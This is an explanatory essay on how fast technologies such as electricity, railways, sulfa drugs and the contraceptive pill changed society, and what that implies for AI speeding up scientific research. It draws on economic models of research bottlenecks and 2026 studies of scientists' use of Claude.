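Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than official figures showed, once they included this kind of hidden investment in computers and software. They inferred the size of that investment from stock prices, since investors value companies with a lot of computing equipment at much more than the equipment cost. If investors were too optimistic, the estimate is too high.

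The J-curve probably explains only a small part of the delay with electricity. It applies when firms are going through an expensive reorganisation that statisticians fail to count, and most owners before 1914 had not started one.

A more serious difficulty in applying the idea to AI is that a company wasting money on it would at first look the same as one investing wisely, so poor results today can't confirm that good ones are coming. Evidence that early adopters later pull ahead would help. Kristina McElheran and colleagues reported in 2025 that American manufacturers that adopted AI did become less productive at first, and that early adopters later grew faster. Their data end in 2021, before ChatGPT, and AI for a production line may differ from a chatbot in an office.

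### Has AI shortened the delay?

The delay between invention and access has clearly shortened. Most of the world could use ChatGPT within a year of its release in November 2022, whereas the long-run trend would suggest eight years. People already had phones, computers and internet connections, so they did not have to wait for new infrastructure, as early users of electricity had to wait for power stations.

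About 17 percent of American companies used AI in March 2026. Electric motors passed 17 percent of factory power sometime between 1899 and 1909, at least ten years before the productivity surge. A share of companies is different from a share of horsepower, but the example is a reason not to read adoption figures as a forecast of imminent gains.

Reorganisation is rarer still. In a 2025 McKinsey survey cited by Baily and colleagues, only 21 percent of companies using generative AI said they had fundamentally redesigned even some of their work around it, and 80 percent saw no tangible effect on overall earnings. By November 2025, 39 percent of McKinsey's respondents reported some effect on earnings. That question covered all kinds of AI, so the two earnings figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that the benefits were starting to spread.

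Most measured gains from AI come from people doing their old jobs with a new tool, as the Taftville mill did with its motor. In studies that Baily and colleagues list, customer service staff became 14 percent more productive with an AI assistant, and programmers finished a task 56 percent faster. These gains are much larger than manufacturers got from replacing a steam engine. Power was a tiny part of a factory's costs, while wages are the largest cost for most companies, so AI can save them a lot of money even before they redesign how they work.

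How much time generative AI saves across the economy is uncertain. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming surveyed American workers in late 2024 and found that users believed it saved them 5.4 percent of their working hours, or 1.4 percent of all workers' hours. But saved time does not always become extra output. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of 25,000 workers to official records. Users reported saving about 3 percent of their time, but the records showed almost no effect on earnings or hours up to 2024. Both studies predate most use of agents, which can take over whole tasks, so the savings are probably larger now.

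American output per hour has grown by roughly 2 to 3 percent a year since 2023, compared with about 1.5 percent between 2005 and 2019. AI may account for some of the improvement. It is too early to say how much, because the economy was also recovering from the pandemic and productivity growth often varies this much from year to year.

Crafts thought that AI would take effect sooner than steam or electricity did. His reasons, given in the University of Sussex's *AI’s emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers* (2021), were that countries now spend more on research, have better ways of financing new businesses, and have become quicker at exploiting inventions. He said this before ChatGPT, and the case has become stronger since. A company can change its software without rebuilding its premises. And unlike electric motors, which could not help design factories, AI can write much of the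 new software.

However, many organisations have existing arrangements that could delay the benefits of AI, much as the old shafts delayed those of electricity. A hospital or an insurance company may have records in incompatible formats, rules that require a person to sign each decision, and job descriptions that nobody has revised for years. Better AI alone will not remove all of these obstacles, and managers may reasonably hesitate to replace procedures that work.

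The same distinction applies to research. A laboratory that gives its staff a chatbot has access to AI, but it has reorganised its work only if it also changes which experiments it runs, how it runs them and who decides. If AI follows the pattern of unit drive, the largest gains should come first in new companies and laboratories designed around it, and could be well under way there before they show up in national averages.

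## Whether a single invention can change a society quickly

Electric motors did little for American productivity until factory owners had also changed their buildings, their machines and the way people worked. Some inventions have needed far fewer such changes, and a few of these cut deaths from disease or altered the balance of power between countries within ten years. But a change that follows an invention may have other causes, so historians who credit the invention have to consider what would have happened without it.

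### Hard and soft determinism

Karl Marx wrote in 1847 that the hand-mill gives you a society with feudal lords, and the steam-mill one with industrial capitalists. The economist Robert Heilbroner defended part of this claim in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). He thought steam power partly determined how people worked, because a steam-powered mill needs workers who come to one place and keep strict hours, and managers to coordinate them. But the Soviet Union used much the same machines as capitalist countries, so he suggested that Marx should have said "industrial manager" instead of "industrial capitalist".

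He also gave an example in which society determined whether a technology succeeded. The French and then the English tried making goods from interchangeable parts, but there was too little demand or government interest. The method caught on in America, where wages were high, there was no guild tradition and the government supported it.

Heilbroner called his position "soft determinism". The historians Merritt Roe Smith and Leo Marx later drew a similar distinction between hard and soft determinism, according to the course notes *Technological Determinism (MSTU 4020; Week 2)*. Hard determinism holds that technology itself has the power to change society, while soft determinism treats technology as one part of a social, economic, political and cultural setting. Historians who have closely studied the origins of technologies generally reject the hard version, according to the summary of Smith's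 *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994).

The answer may also depend on a technology's age. A review of that book, also titled *Does Technology Drive History?*, describes Thomas Hughes's idea of "technological momentum". Hughes thought that people have a lot of control over a young technical system, but that a mature one is hard to change and influences them more.

Hard determinism is easy to test because it implies that an invention should have much the same effect wherever people adopt it. Soft determinism is harder to test because it fits almost any outcome. To make it useful, a historian has to take one invention and compare what happened with a counterfactual, which is an estimate of what would have happened without it.

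### The stirrup

The most famous claim of this kind is the historian Lynn White's argument, in *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962), that the stirrup led to feudalism in Europe. Stirrups helped a rider stay in the saddle while he held a heavy lance under his arm and struck with the full force of a galloping horse. This way of fighting was very effective, but horses, armour and training were expensive. White thought the Frankish ruler Charles Martel therefore took land from the Church in the eighth century and granted it to warriors who promised to serve him on horseback. In White's account, these warriors became the knights and lords of feudal Europe.

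Peter Sawyer and Rodney Hilton attacked the book the following year. *The Great Stirrup Controversy* recounts that Sawyer, who dealt with the stirrup, accused White of "technical determinism". Sawyer argued that stirrups made a new way of fighting possible, but that their existence could not explain why anyone adopted it. Hilton made similar objections to White's chapter on ploughs and farming. Later, Bernard Bachrach argued that Martel's armies hardly used stirrups, an objection that MIT OpenCourseWare (2016) calls particularly destructive.

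Comparing societies also counts against a strong version of the thesis. Chinese riders had stirrups by the fourth century and Byzantine cavalry had them by about 600, but neither society became feudal in the way the Frankish kingdom did. White's answer was that a new device opens a door but does not compel anyone to go through it. But then something else has to explain why the Franks became feudal, and that cause might have produced feudalism without stirrups, since rulers can also grant land in return for service on foot. If Bachrach is right, the stirrup explains little about Frankish feudalism.

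### What American railways saved

Historians cannot measure the stirrup's effect, but the economist Robert Fogel put a number on the effect of railways. In the early 1960s, nearly all economic historians believed that America could not have grown as it did without them. Fogel estimated how much more it would have cost to move farm products by river, canal and wagon if the United States had had no railways in 1890. He called this extra cost the "social saving".

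Lance Davis explains the calculation in a review of Fogel's 1964 book. For trade between the Midwest and the rest of the country, Fogel worked out the cost of sending wheat, corn, beef and pork along 30 of 825 possible routes. He added the cost of lost cargoes, slower journeys and canals that froze in winter. The saving from railroads came to only 0.6 percent of national output. For shorter journeys to local markets, he estimated some indirect costs and the value of farmland that, without railroads, would have been too far from water to be worth using. Together these added 2.1 percent.

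The total was therefore 2.7 percent, and new canals and better roads would have reduced it. Davis sums up the book's conclusion by saying that, without railways, America would have reached its 1 January 1890 income per person by 31 March that year.

Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, measured each county's market access, meaning how cheaply it could trade with all the others. A new railway line can improve a county's market access even if it runs through a different state. They estimated that farmland would have lost 60 percent of its value without railways, and that extra canals would have helped little. Fogel had assumed that farmers would abandon land too far from water, whereas Donaldson and Hornbeck estimated the loss everywhere. Even so, this loss was equivalent to only 3.2 percent of national output, because income from farmland was a small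 part of the economy.

*Growth Off the Rails* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg, 2024) gives a much larger estimate, based on manufacturing. Earlier estimates assumed that businesses were already using the right amount of labour, materials and capital, but many factories were too small, perhaps because they could not borrow enough or because they kept prices high. On average, manufacturers spent about 80 cents for every dollar of goods they sold. If a railway led a factory to spend another $100 on workers and materials, it would produce about $125 of extra goods. The country would gain the extra $25, but a calculation of transport costs leaves this gain out.

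Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that this effect was worth 5.5 percent of national output in 1890. Adding Fogel's 2.7 percent brings the total loss without railways to about three times his estimate. If fewer people would also have moved to the United States, the estimated loss rises to 27 percent. Much of that loss reflects a smaller population, so the figure is a worse measure of how much railways improved people's lives.

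The difference between 2.7 and 8.2 percent is relevant to AI because Acemoglu also multiplies cost savings by the share of the economy they affect. He estimates that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66 percent in ten years. If AI leads undersized businesses to expand, that estimate will be too low for the same reason that Fogel's was. But none of these figures shows that railways changed the economy quickly. The first American lines opened around 1830, so a gain of 8.2 percent by 1890 works out at about 0.14 percentage points a year.

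### The inventor and the invention

A different counterfactual removes only the inventor. This usually makes much less difference, because several people often invent the same thing at about the same time. Lipperhey failed to get a patent on the telescope, partly because another Dutchman applied for one within weeks. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone on 14 February 1876.

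Heilbroner took such coincidences as evidence that inventors work along a shared frontier of knowledge. Inventors also depend on the same materials and skills. James Watt, for example, understood how to improve the steam engine before anyone could make a cylinder accurate enough for his design. Once the knowledge and skills are available, someone is likely to combine them.

If Lipperhey had never lived, Galileo would probably have heard about the telescope from someone else around the same time. But if nobody had been able to make a telescope, he could not have seen Jupiter's moons. Simultaneous invention is therefore a good reason to doubt that a particular inventor changed history, but not to think that the invention was unimportant.

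One person sometimes seems to affect when a technology arrives. The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic failed in 1858 after about a month, and the public lost confidence in the project. The American businessman Cyrus Field kept raising money, and a lasting cable began working in 1866. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) suggests that his persistence may have brought fast communication across the Atlantic forward by years.

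If any one AI company had never existed, science would probably be much the same, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all build language models that can help with research. This is a separate question from how much language models affect science overall.

### Sulfa drugs

Sulfa drugs were the first effective treatment for several infectious diseases. In the early 1930s, researchers at the German company IG Farben tested dyes on infected mice and found one that cured them. French scientists then discovered that the body breaks the dye down into a simpler chemical, sulfanilamide. The patent on sulfanilamide had expired, so any company could make it, and American doctors began to prescribe it widely in 1937.

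Deaths fell almost immediately. *Modern Medicine and the Twentieth Century Decline in Mortality* (2010), by Seema Jayachandran, Adriana Lleras-Muney and Kimberly Smith, measured the effect by comparing deaths from diseases that sulfa drugs could treat with deaths from diseases they could not, such as tuberculosis. The table shows the paper's estimates of how much the drugs reduced American deaths between 1937 and 1943.

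| Cause of death | Reduction due to sulfa drugs |
|---|---|
| Scarlet fever | 52–65% |
| Pregnancy and childbirth | 24–36% |
| Pneumonia | 17–32% |
| All causes | 2–3% |

This is strong evidence, because the improvement began when the drugs arrived and was concentrated in the diseases they treated. Life expectancy rose by 0.4 to 0.7 years as a result, which is a lot for one type of drug in six years. The effect on total deaths was small because most people died of other causes. White Americans benefited more than black Americans, perhaps because they found it easier to see a doctor.

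The speed was also dangerous. In 1937 an American company sold sulfanilamide dissolved in a poisonous liquid that it had not tested, and more than a hundred people died. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. An equally good drug would take longer to reach patients today.

### Nuclear weapons

Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945. Over about a thousand years before that, explosives had gone from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to about twice as powerful. Grace estimates that the Nagasaki bomb was about 4,500 times as powerful as its weight in TNT. At the earlier rate of improvement, that increase would have taken roughly seven thousand years.

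The political effects were also fast. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and within a few years both it and the United States had reorganised their military plans around nuclear weapons. One government with a few bombs was enough to change how others behaved, so these effects did not depend on millions of people adopting the invention.

Nuclear physics explains why the atomic bomb was so powerful, but the speed of its development depended heavily on government spending. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built it, cost about $23 billion in 2018 prices. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* points out that engineers also had to find ways to produce enough uranium and plutonium. Several other countries were working on the problem, so somebody would almost certainly have built a bomb eventually, but it could easily have taken many more years without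 a wartime government willing to pay for whole new factories.

### The contraceptive pill

American regulators approved the contraceptive pill in 1960, and married women took it up quickly. Most young single women had to wait until the late 1960s or later. In many states, doctors could not prescribe it to an unmarried woman under 21 without parental consent until legislatures and courts lowered the legal age of adulthood.

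Women's careers changed soon afterwards. Women made up about 10 percent of first-year law students in 1970 and 36 percent in 1980. Goldin and Katz (2002), in *The Power of the Pill*, note that women graduates also began to marry later around the same time. They argue that the pill made long professional training easier for women, who no longer had to choose between delaying sex and risking a pregnancy that would end their studies. When many women marry later, the others also face less pressure to marry early.

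The women's movement, new laws against discrimination and legal abortion arrived within a few years of the pill, so timing alone is weak evidence of the pill's effect. Goldin and Katz describe their case as "a collage of evidence". Their best comparison is between states with different laws. Fewer young single women married young in states where they could get the pill earlier.

Caitlin Myers revisited the question in *The Power of Abortion Policy* (2017), using a new record of when each state changed its laws. She found that access to abortion explained the delay in marriage and motherhood much better than access to the pill did. The pill may still have helped women plan careers, but we can no longer safely credit it with most of the change. Its effect is much less certain than the effect of sulfa drugs, because researchers could compare diseases that sulfa drugs affected with diseases that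 they did not.

### A survey of sudden jumps

These examples are famous because they were fast, so they can't show how common fast change is. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, tried to find out by collecting data on 38 measures of technological progress, including the height of buildings, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the price of books.

The researchers expressed each jump as the number of years of earlier progress that had arrived at once. Suppose a measure stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new invention takes it to 800. That gain would normally have taken 100 years, so it arrived 95 years early, and they call it a 95-year jump.

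AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated 2020) found 88 jumps of more than ten years' progress, 39 of them of more than a hundred years, in 20 of the 38 trends it examined. Many of those 20 trends were too irregular for the jumps to mean much. The researchers judged that only ten events had clearly produced a jump of more than a hundred years.

| Year | Event | What jumped |
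|---|---|---|
| About 2650 BCE | Pyramid of Djoser, Egypt | Height of the tallest structure |
| 1858 | The steamship *Great Eastern* | Size of the largest ship |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic |
| 1866 | Second working transatlantic cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic |
| 1918 | The Paris Gun, a German cannon | Altitude reached by a man-made object |
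| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of travel across the Atlantic |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge, New York | Longest bridge span |
| 1945 | First nuclear weapons | Explosive power for a given weight |
| 1957 | First intercontinental missile | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic |
| 1987 | A new ceramic superconductor | Highest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance |

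About a third of the trends AI Impacts studied contained a large, clear jump. The researchers treat this as a rough upper limit for technologies in general, because they chose trends in which they expected to find jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately found a big jump in 12 of 50 technologies. It assumes that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would leave 8 percent of the 50.

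Several of the ten events had little effect on society. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years and never filled its holds. The 1858 cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Some important inventions, however, produced no clear jump. Printing cut the doubling time of European book production from 104 years to 43, but the jump in the number of books was not much larger than others in nearby centuries. Penicillin produced no sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling.

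Jumps were also much more common in single features of a product, such as a ship's size, than in how useful or economical it was. Even nuclear weapons were not clearly a cheaper way to produce an explosion. A record score on one AI benchmark may likewise be weak evidence of how much more a scientist can do.

Steady progress can have a sudden effect when a technology passes a threshold. Aeroplanes became faster and flew further every year after 1903, but this made no difference to Atlantic crossings until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. By then aeroplanes were several times faster than ships, so the top speed for a crossing jumped. The first intercontinental missile brought a similar jump, though Grace notes that someone watching the speeds of rockets and aeroplanes could plausibly have predicted it.

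Agents may have a threshold of this kind. Suppose a research task has 20 steps and a mistake in any of them ruins the result. An agent that gets each step right 90 percent of the time will complete the task correctly about 12 percent of the time. If its accuracy on each step rises to 99 percent, it will succeed about 82 percent of the time. These figures are only an illustration, because real agents can often notice and correct their mistakes, but they show how a modest improvement in accuracy could make an agent much more useful.

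### What made the fast cases fast

Sulfa drugs and the contraceptive pill needed few other changes before people could benefit from them. Doctors and pharmacies already existed, and patients only had to swallow a tablet. Where part of this system was missing, the benefits came later or were smaller, as with single women who could not legally get the pill. The atomic bomb did need a new industry, but one government paid for all of it and was the only customer.

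All three also depended on earlier work, and leaving it out makes them look faster than they were. Doctors could use sulfa drugs against bacteria because Koch and others had spent decades establishing which bacteria caused which diseases. Effective treatment took more than 250 years, counting from Leeuwenhoek's microscope.

An AI tool could spread through research as fast as sulfa drugs spread through medicine if it runs on scientists' existing computers and they can check its answers quickly. A drug that AI helps to design will still need years of trials. Governments could shorten other delays by paying for data and automated laboratories, but money alone may not produce another Manhattan Project. That project had to deliver a weapon to one army, while AI's effect on science depends on thousands of laboratories that each choose how to work.

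## How the slowest step limits the speed of research

Scientists can adopt an AI tool within weeks and still gain little if it speeds up a part of their work that was already fast. Economists disagree about how to combine the steps of a research project in their models. Some formulas multiply the steps and others add them, so their estimates of how much AI could speed up research differ widely.

### Multiplying the steps or adding them

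The four factors that Agrawal and colleagues multiply each describe one stage of research:

research productivity = α × β × γ × δ

The Greek letters stand for how productive a team is at finding a question (α), thinking of an idea that might answer it (β), designing something to test (γ) and testing it (δ). Scientists often go back a stage, which the formula leaves out. The four are multiplied, so output is low if one stage goes badly, but a tenfold gain at any stage raises output tenfold even if the other three don't change.

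This makes sense if AI makes designs better. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 molecules a year and 2 of them work. If AI helps chemists choose molecules so well that 20 in every 100 work, the laboratory gets ten times as many results from the same number of tests. (There is a ceiling, because no more than 100 in every 100 can work.)

It makes much less sense if AI only produces designs faster, because a project takes as long as all its steps combined. Suppose a project takes 100 days: 10 to find a question, 10 to come up with an idea, 20 to design an experiment and 60 to run it.

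| Change | Length of project | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Design becomes 10 times faster | 82 days | 1.22 times |
| Question, idea and design all become 10 times faster | 64 days | 1.56 times |
| Question, idea and design take no time at all | 60 days | 1.67 times |
| Testing becomes twice as fast | 70 days | 1.43 times |

Tenfold faster design multiplies output by ten in the first formula and by 1.22 here. Doubling the speed of testing would help more. The general rule is:

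gain in speed = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s)

where p is the share of the time that a step used to take and s is how many times faster it has become. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the same argument about computers in 1967.

The addition rule shows how soon one project ends, but not how many projects a laboratory can finish. Staff can plan another experiment while cells grow for the first, so waiting does not necessarily reduce the number of results. A shortage of equipment can reduce it. If every project needs the laboratory's only microscope for 60 days, the laboratory can finish only about six projects a year, however quickly its staff design them.

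### Weak links

The two formulas differ in whether progress in one step can make up for a lack of it in another. In the multiplying formula it always can, since designs that are ten times better fully offset testing that is ten times slower. In the adding formula, every project needs its 60 days of testing, however good the designs are.

Charles Jones, one of the economists who estimated the long fall in research productivity, thinks the truth lies in between. He compares production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. In a 2019 paper, he, Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones applied this idea to AI. As machines take over some tasks and keep improving at them, those tasks become cheap, and people spend a smaller share of their time and money on them. The tasks that machines can't do take up a growing share, until progress on those tasks largely determines the overall rate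 of growth.

In the 100-day project, for example, testing takes up 60 percent of the time at first. Once the other three steps become ten times faster, testing takes up 94 percent, so making those steps ten times faster again would save less than four days.

In *What if we could automate invention?*, Clancy (2026) uses the 2019 paper to look for a possibility between growth that slows to a halt and growth without limit. Jones and Christopher Tonetti have since modeled how weak links could make growth accelerate more slowly, even if machines eventually do most tasks.

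Weak links do not always mean slow growth, however. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues (2026) set out several possible paths for the American economy. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then and the economy grows by 15 percent a year. Weak links explain why partial automation can disappoint, but someone still has to find out which research tasks are the weak links and whether scientists can get around them.

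### What scientists use Claude for

The most detailed attempt to do this for science is Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), which Benjamin Jones led with Johannes Hermle and Lukas Althoff. They examined 207,049 research sessions from August and September 2026, 128,914 in Claude's ordinary interfaces and 78,135 in Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs. They also surveyed 528 scientists.

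The study uses SciNet, a list of 7,262 research tasks in 34 fields with estimates of how long researchers spend on each. A language model assigned every session to a field and a task, so that Anthropic's researchers did not have to read private conversations. In a check on 5,000 invented conversations, the model chose the right field 83 percent of the time but the right task only 69 percent, according to a Korean summary (Park, 2026, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서*). The results for broad types of work are therefore more reliable than those for single tasks.

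| Type of work | Share of research time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering data | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Analysing data | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

The time shares leave out teaching, reviewing and other duties. SciNet estimates that these duties take up 63.4 percent of researchers' time, so a tool that saved a third of a scientist's research time would free only about an eighth of the working week.

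The 528 scientists ranked ideas as the type of work most important to results, followed by gathering data. They use Claude least for these two types of work, relative to the time each takes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) lists several possible explanations from Anthropic: gathering data often involves physical work, some scientists prefer to come up with their own ideas, and an idea that comes up during an analysis may be counted as analysis.

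*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study of 1,819 academic users of ChatGPT, gives some support to the last explanation. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. But scientists who were exploring a new direction often asked ChatGPT what to investigate, and those who already had a question asked it to refine or criticise the question.

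The ranking also gives some support to multiplying rather than adding. Scientists rank ideas first even though ideas take up only 7 percent of the time, presumably because a better idea makes all the later work worth more, as the multiplying formula assumes. An AI that gave scientists much better ideas could therefore do more for research than one that took over all their data analysis.

Scientists mostly use Claude for what it does well. Anthropic had a language model compare research tasks in pairs and rank them by how well AI could do them. The top fifth, which included plotting data and running statistical tests, made up about twice as large a share of Claude sessions as of research time, and four times as large a share in Claude Code. Hardly anyone used Claude for the bottom fifth, which included purifying a mixture in a laboratory.

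Use also varies greatly by field. Computer science has 4.3 percent of the world's researchers but accounted for 32.7 percent of the Claude Code sessions, while researchers in chemistry and medicine used Claude less than their numbers would suggest. The data cover only personal subscriptions to one company's product, so they leave out scientists who use AI through an employer or use a competitor's product instead.

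### From saved time to faster science

Anthropic then used an economic model to estimate how much more research the same budget could produce. The fullest description is in an article from the Chinese technology publication 新智元, *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告：全球科研产出或拉爆16倍* (2026). If current AI were used everywhere, it could take over 27 to 52 percent of researchers' hours, with a median of 38 percent. The model assumes that a researcher costs $95 an hour and an agent $30, and that the agent needs 12 minutes to replace an hour of human work. On these assumptions, AI does $95 worth of work for $6, about a sixteenth of the price.

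| Field | Current AI, used everywhere | AI does all non-physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 2.02 times | 15–16 times |
| Computer science | 1.96 times | 15–16 times |
| Chemistry | 1.41 times | 3–4 times |

In a middle scenario, where AI does three quarters of the non-physical work, the gain is about 8 times in computer science, 6 times in economics and 2 to 3 times in laboratory fields. These gains are calculated and have not been observed.

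The figures for current AI hardly depend on the details of the model. If AI takes over 27 percent of the hours at a sixteenth of the cost, simple addition gives a gain of 1.34 times. If it takes over 52 percent, the gain is 1.95 times. The study's own figures are close to these, ranging from 1.35 for the arts to 2.02 for statistics. The arts need little physical work, but they depend on interpretation, which AI does less well by Anthropic's ratings. The gains depend mostly on whether AI can take over that much of the work to the same standard.

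The ceiling of about 16 comes from the assumed prices, not from how intelligent the AI is. If AI did everything in a field for a sixteenth of the cost, the same budget would pay for 16 times as much research. If that cost halved, the budget would pay for 32 times as much.

The result for chemistry is harder to explain. Physical work takes up 38 to 41 percent of research time in chemistry, materials science, biomedicine and agriculture. If 40 percent of the work stays as it is and the rest costs nothing, the gain by simple addition is at most 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5 times. Including the cost of AI lowers the gain to 2.3 times, but Anthropic's model gives 3 to 4 times.

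Part of the explanation is that scientists in the model move the effort AI frees to the steps where AI can't help, such as experiments. But this shift alone can't produce more than a 2.5-fold increase in results. If laboratory work used to take 40 percent of the budget, spending the whole budget on it would pay for at most 2.5 times as much, and each result would still need the same amount. The model must therefore let thinking done with AI replace some of the laboratory work behind each result.

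A standard formula from economics shows what this involves. It assumes that scientists can replace some laboratory work with thinking, but only with increasing difficulty:

gain = 1 ÷ (p + (1 − p) × √c)²

Here p is the physical share of the work and c is the cost of AI relative to a person. With p = 0.4 and c = 1/16, the gain is 3.3 times, within Anthropic's range, and each result takes 45 percent less laboratory work but 2.2 times as much analysis and planning as before. With no physical work, the gain is 16 times, equal to the ceiling.

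The main question, then, is whether twice as much thinking can replace almost half of the experiments. This seems plausible for a chemist choosing among thousands of similar molecules, but much less plausible for a biologist who has to find out what an unfamiliar gene does.

Some omissions make the estimates too high. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) points out that the simulations do not fully account for equipment and materials, or for the quality of the hypotheses. Suppose that equipment and materials take up a third of a laboratory's budget and 40 percent of the labour is physical. Even if AI did all the other work for free, the remaining costs would add up to 60 percent of the budget, so the same money would fund only about 1.7 times as much research.

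Checking is another problem, in computer science as much as in chemistry. Anthropic has hardly any laboratory work to slow it down, but *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that human attention had become the bottleneck there. By August 2026, agents that employees were directing worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. A gain of 15 or 16 times assumes that AI also does the checking and that scientists trust results no person has read.

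About 40 percent of the scientists in Anthropic's survey think AI will be able to carry out entire projects independently by 2030, and 64 percent think it will by 2035. They were mostly active users of AI, so they may be more optimistic than other scientists, but most work in the life and health sciences and know how much physical work research involves. Work already seems to be piling up at the later steps. In Google's survey, scientists told Codreanu and colleagues that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Anthropic's randomised trial *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) found that social scientists with free access to Claude Code started 14 percent more projects but had not produced more papers after six months.

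### Robots, simulations and better experiments

People who expect faster progress reply that scientists can speed up the slow steps too. The most direct way is to automate the physical work. In a "self-driving" laboratory, software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. In 2020, chemists at the University of Liverpool described a robot that moved between ordinary laboratory instruments. It carried out 688 experiments in eight days and found a mixture six times as good at using light to make hydrogen as its starting mixture.

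If robots halved the cost of the physical work in chemistry and AI did everything else, simple addition would give a gain of 4.2 times instead of 2.3. Robots can also work at night and run many experiments side by side, though they can't make cells grow faster.

When robots speed up the physical work of an experiment, interpreting the results correctly can become the next bottleneck. In 2023 the operators of A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported that it had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days with very little human help. Other chemists re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that the lab had not discovered any new materials, partly because its software had misidentified what the robots had made.

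Robots are also best at procedures that people have already worked out. Reinhardt points out in *Teaching AI How Science Actually Works* that much of science consists of adjusting equipment, working out why an experiment failed and noticing that something looks odd. Published papers leave most of this out, so an AI trained on them has had little exposure to it.

A second way around a slow test is to simulate it. By Boeing's account, the company tested 77 wings in wind tunnels while developing the 767 around 1980, but only 11 for the 787 about 25 years later, because engineers could eliminate most poor designs on a computer. The simulations worked because engineers know the equations for how air flows and had decades of measurements to check their programs against. Nobody has comparable equations for the human body. AlphaFold shows that a model can sometimes learn from data instead, but it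 learned from protein structures that other scientists had spent decades determining by experiment.

Finally, scientists can run the same number of experiments but choose them better. *Anthropic's Claude accelerates protein design* reports a test in which Claude models designed proteins to attach to chosen targets, a common first step towards a drug. Typically, 10 to 15 percent of such designs work. When the models handled all the targets in one session, the rate was 22.6 percent for Opus 4.8 and 26.7 percent for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview reached 35.1 percent when it handled one target at a time. At that rate, a laboratory has to make fewer than three proteins on average to get one that works, compared with eight at a rate of 12.5 percent.

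This gain is of the multiplying kind, because the laboratory test itself did not get faster. The comparison is rough, since some targets are much easier than others and the typical rate comes from other projects. A protein that attaches to its target also needs much more development before it can become a medicine.

### Clinical trials

The slowest steps in developing a medicine come after the laboratory work. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American industry group, found that drugs approved between 2011 and 2020 took an average of 10.5 years to go from the first human trial to approval. Only about 8 percent of drugs that entered trials were approved. Suppose the work before trials takes another five years. If AI cut that to one year, the whole process would take 11.5 years instead of 15.5. If AI instead helped companies choose better drugs to test, and 16 percent succeeded,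 they would get twice as many medicines from the same number of drugs entering trials.

Covid-19 vaccines are the clearest case of design taking almost no time. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on the design of their vaccine in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Regulators authorised it in December, 11 months later. Even an instant design would have saved only two days. (The designers could be so quick because researchers had spent years studying related viruses and the technology behind the vaccine.)

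But 11 months is also very fast for trials. Governments paid for factories before they knew whether the vaccine worked, and companies overlapped stages that they usually run one after the other. The virus was also spreading so widely that 196 of about 30,000 volunteers in Moderna's main trial fell ill within months. Of these, 185 had received the placebo, which left little doubt that the vaccine worked. The length of a trial therefore depends partly on money, rules and luck.

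Amodei argues in *Machines of Loving Grace* that trials are often slow because many drugs barely work, and that better drugs would need less testing. Statistical theory partly supports this, because the number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect. A trial of a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many patients.

Safety is different, because a drug can be very effective and still have a rare side effect. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000, a company has to give the drug to about 3,000 people. Slow diseases also take a long time to study. To test whether a drug prevents dementia ten years from now, researchers have to either wait or find an early sign, such as a substance in the blood, that reliably predicts who will develop it. AI could help find such a sign, but researchers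 would still have to follow patients for years to confirm that it works.

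## What AI has discovered so far, and in which fields

In 2026 AI solved problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science that people had worked on for decades or, in one case, since 1859. Its record in biology, medicine and the physical sciences is much more mixed. Mathematicians do not have to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover, and a computer can check their proofs.

### Mathematics in 2026

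In May, OpenAI announced that a language model had settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), this was the first time such a model had resolved even a "somewhat famous" problem. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes of a million dollars each in 2000.

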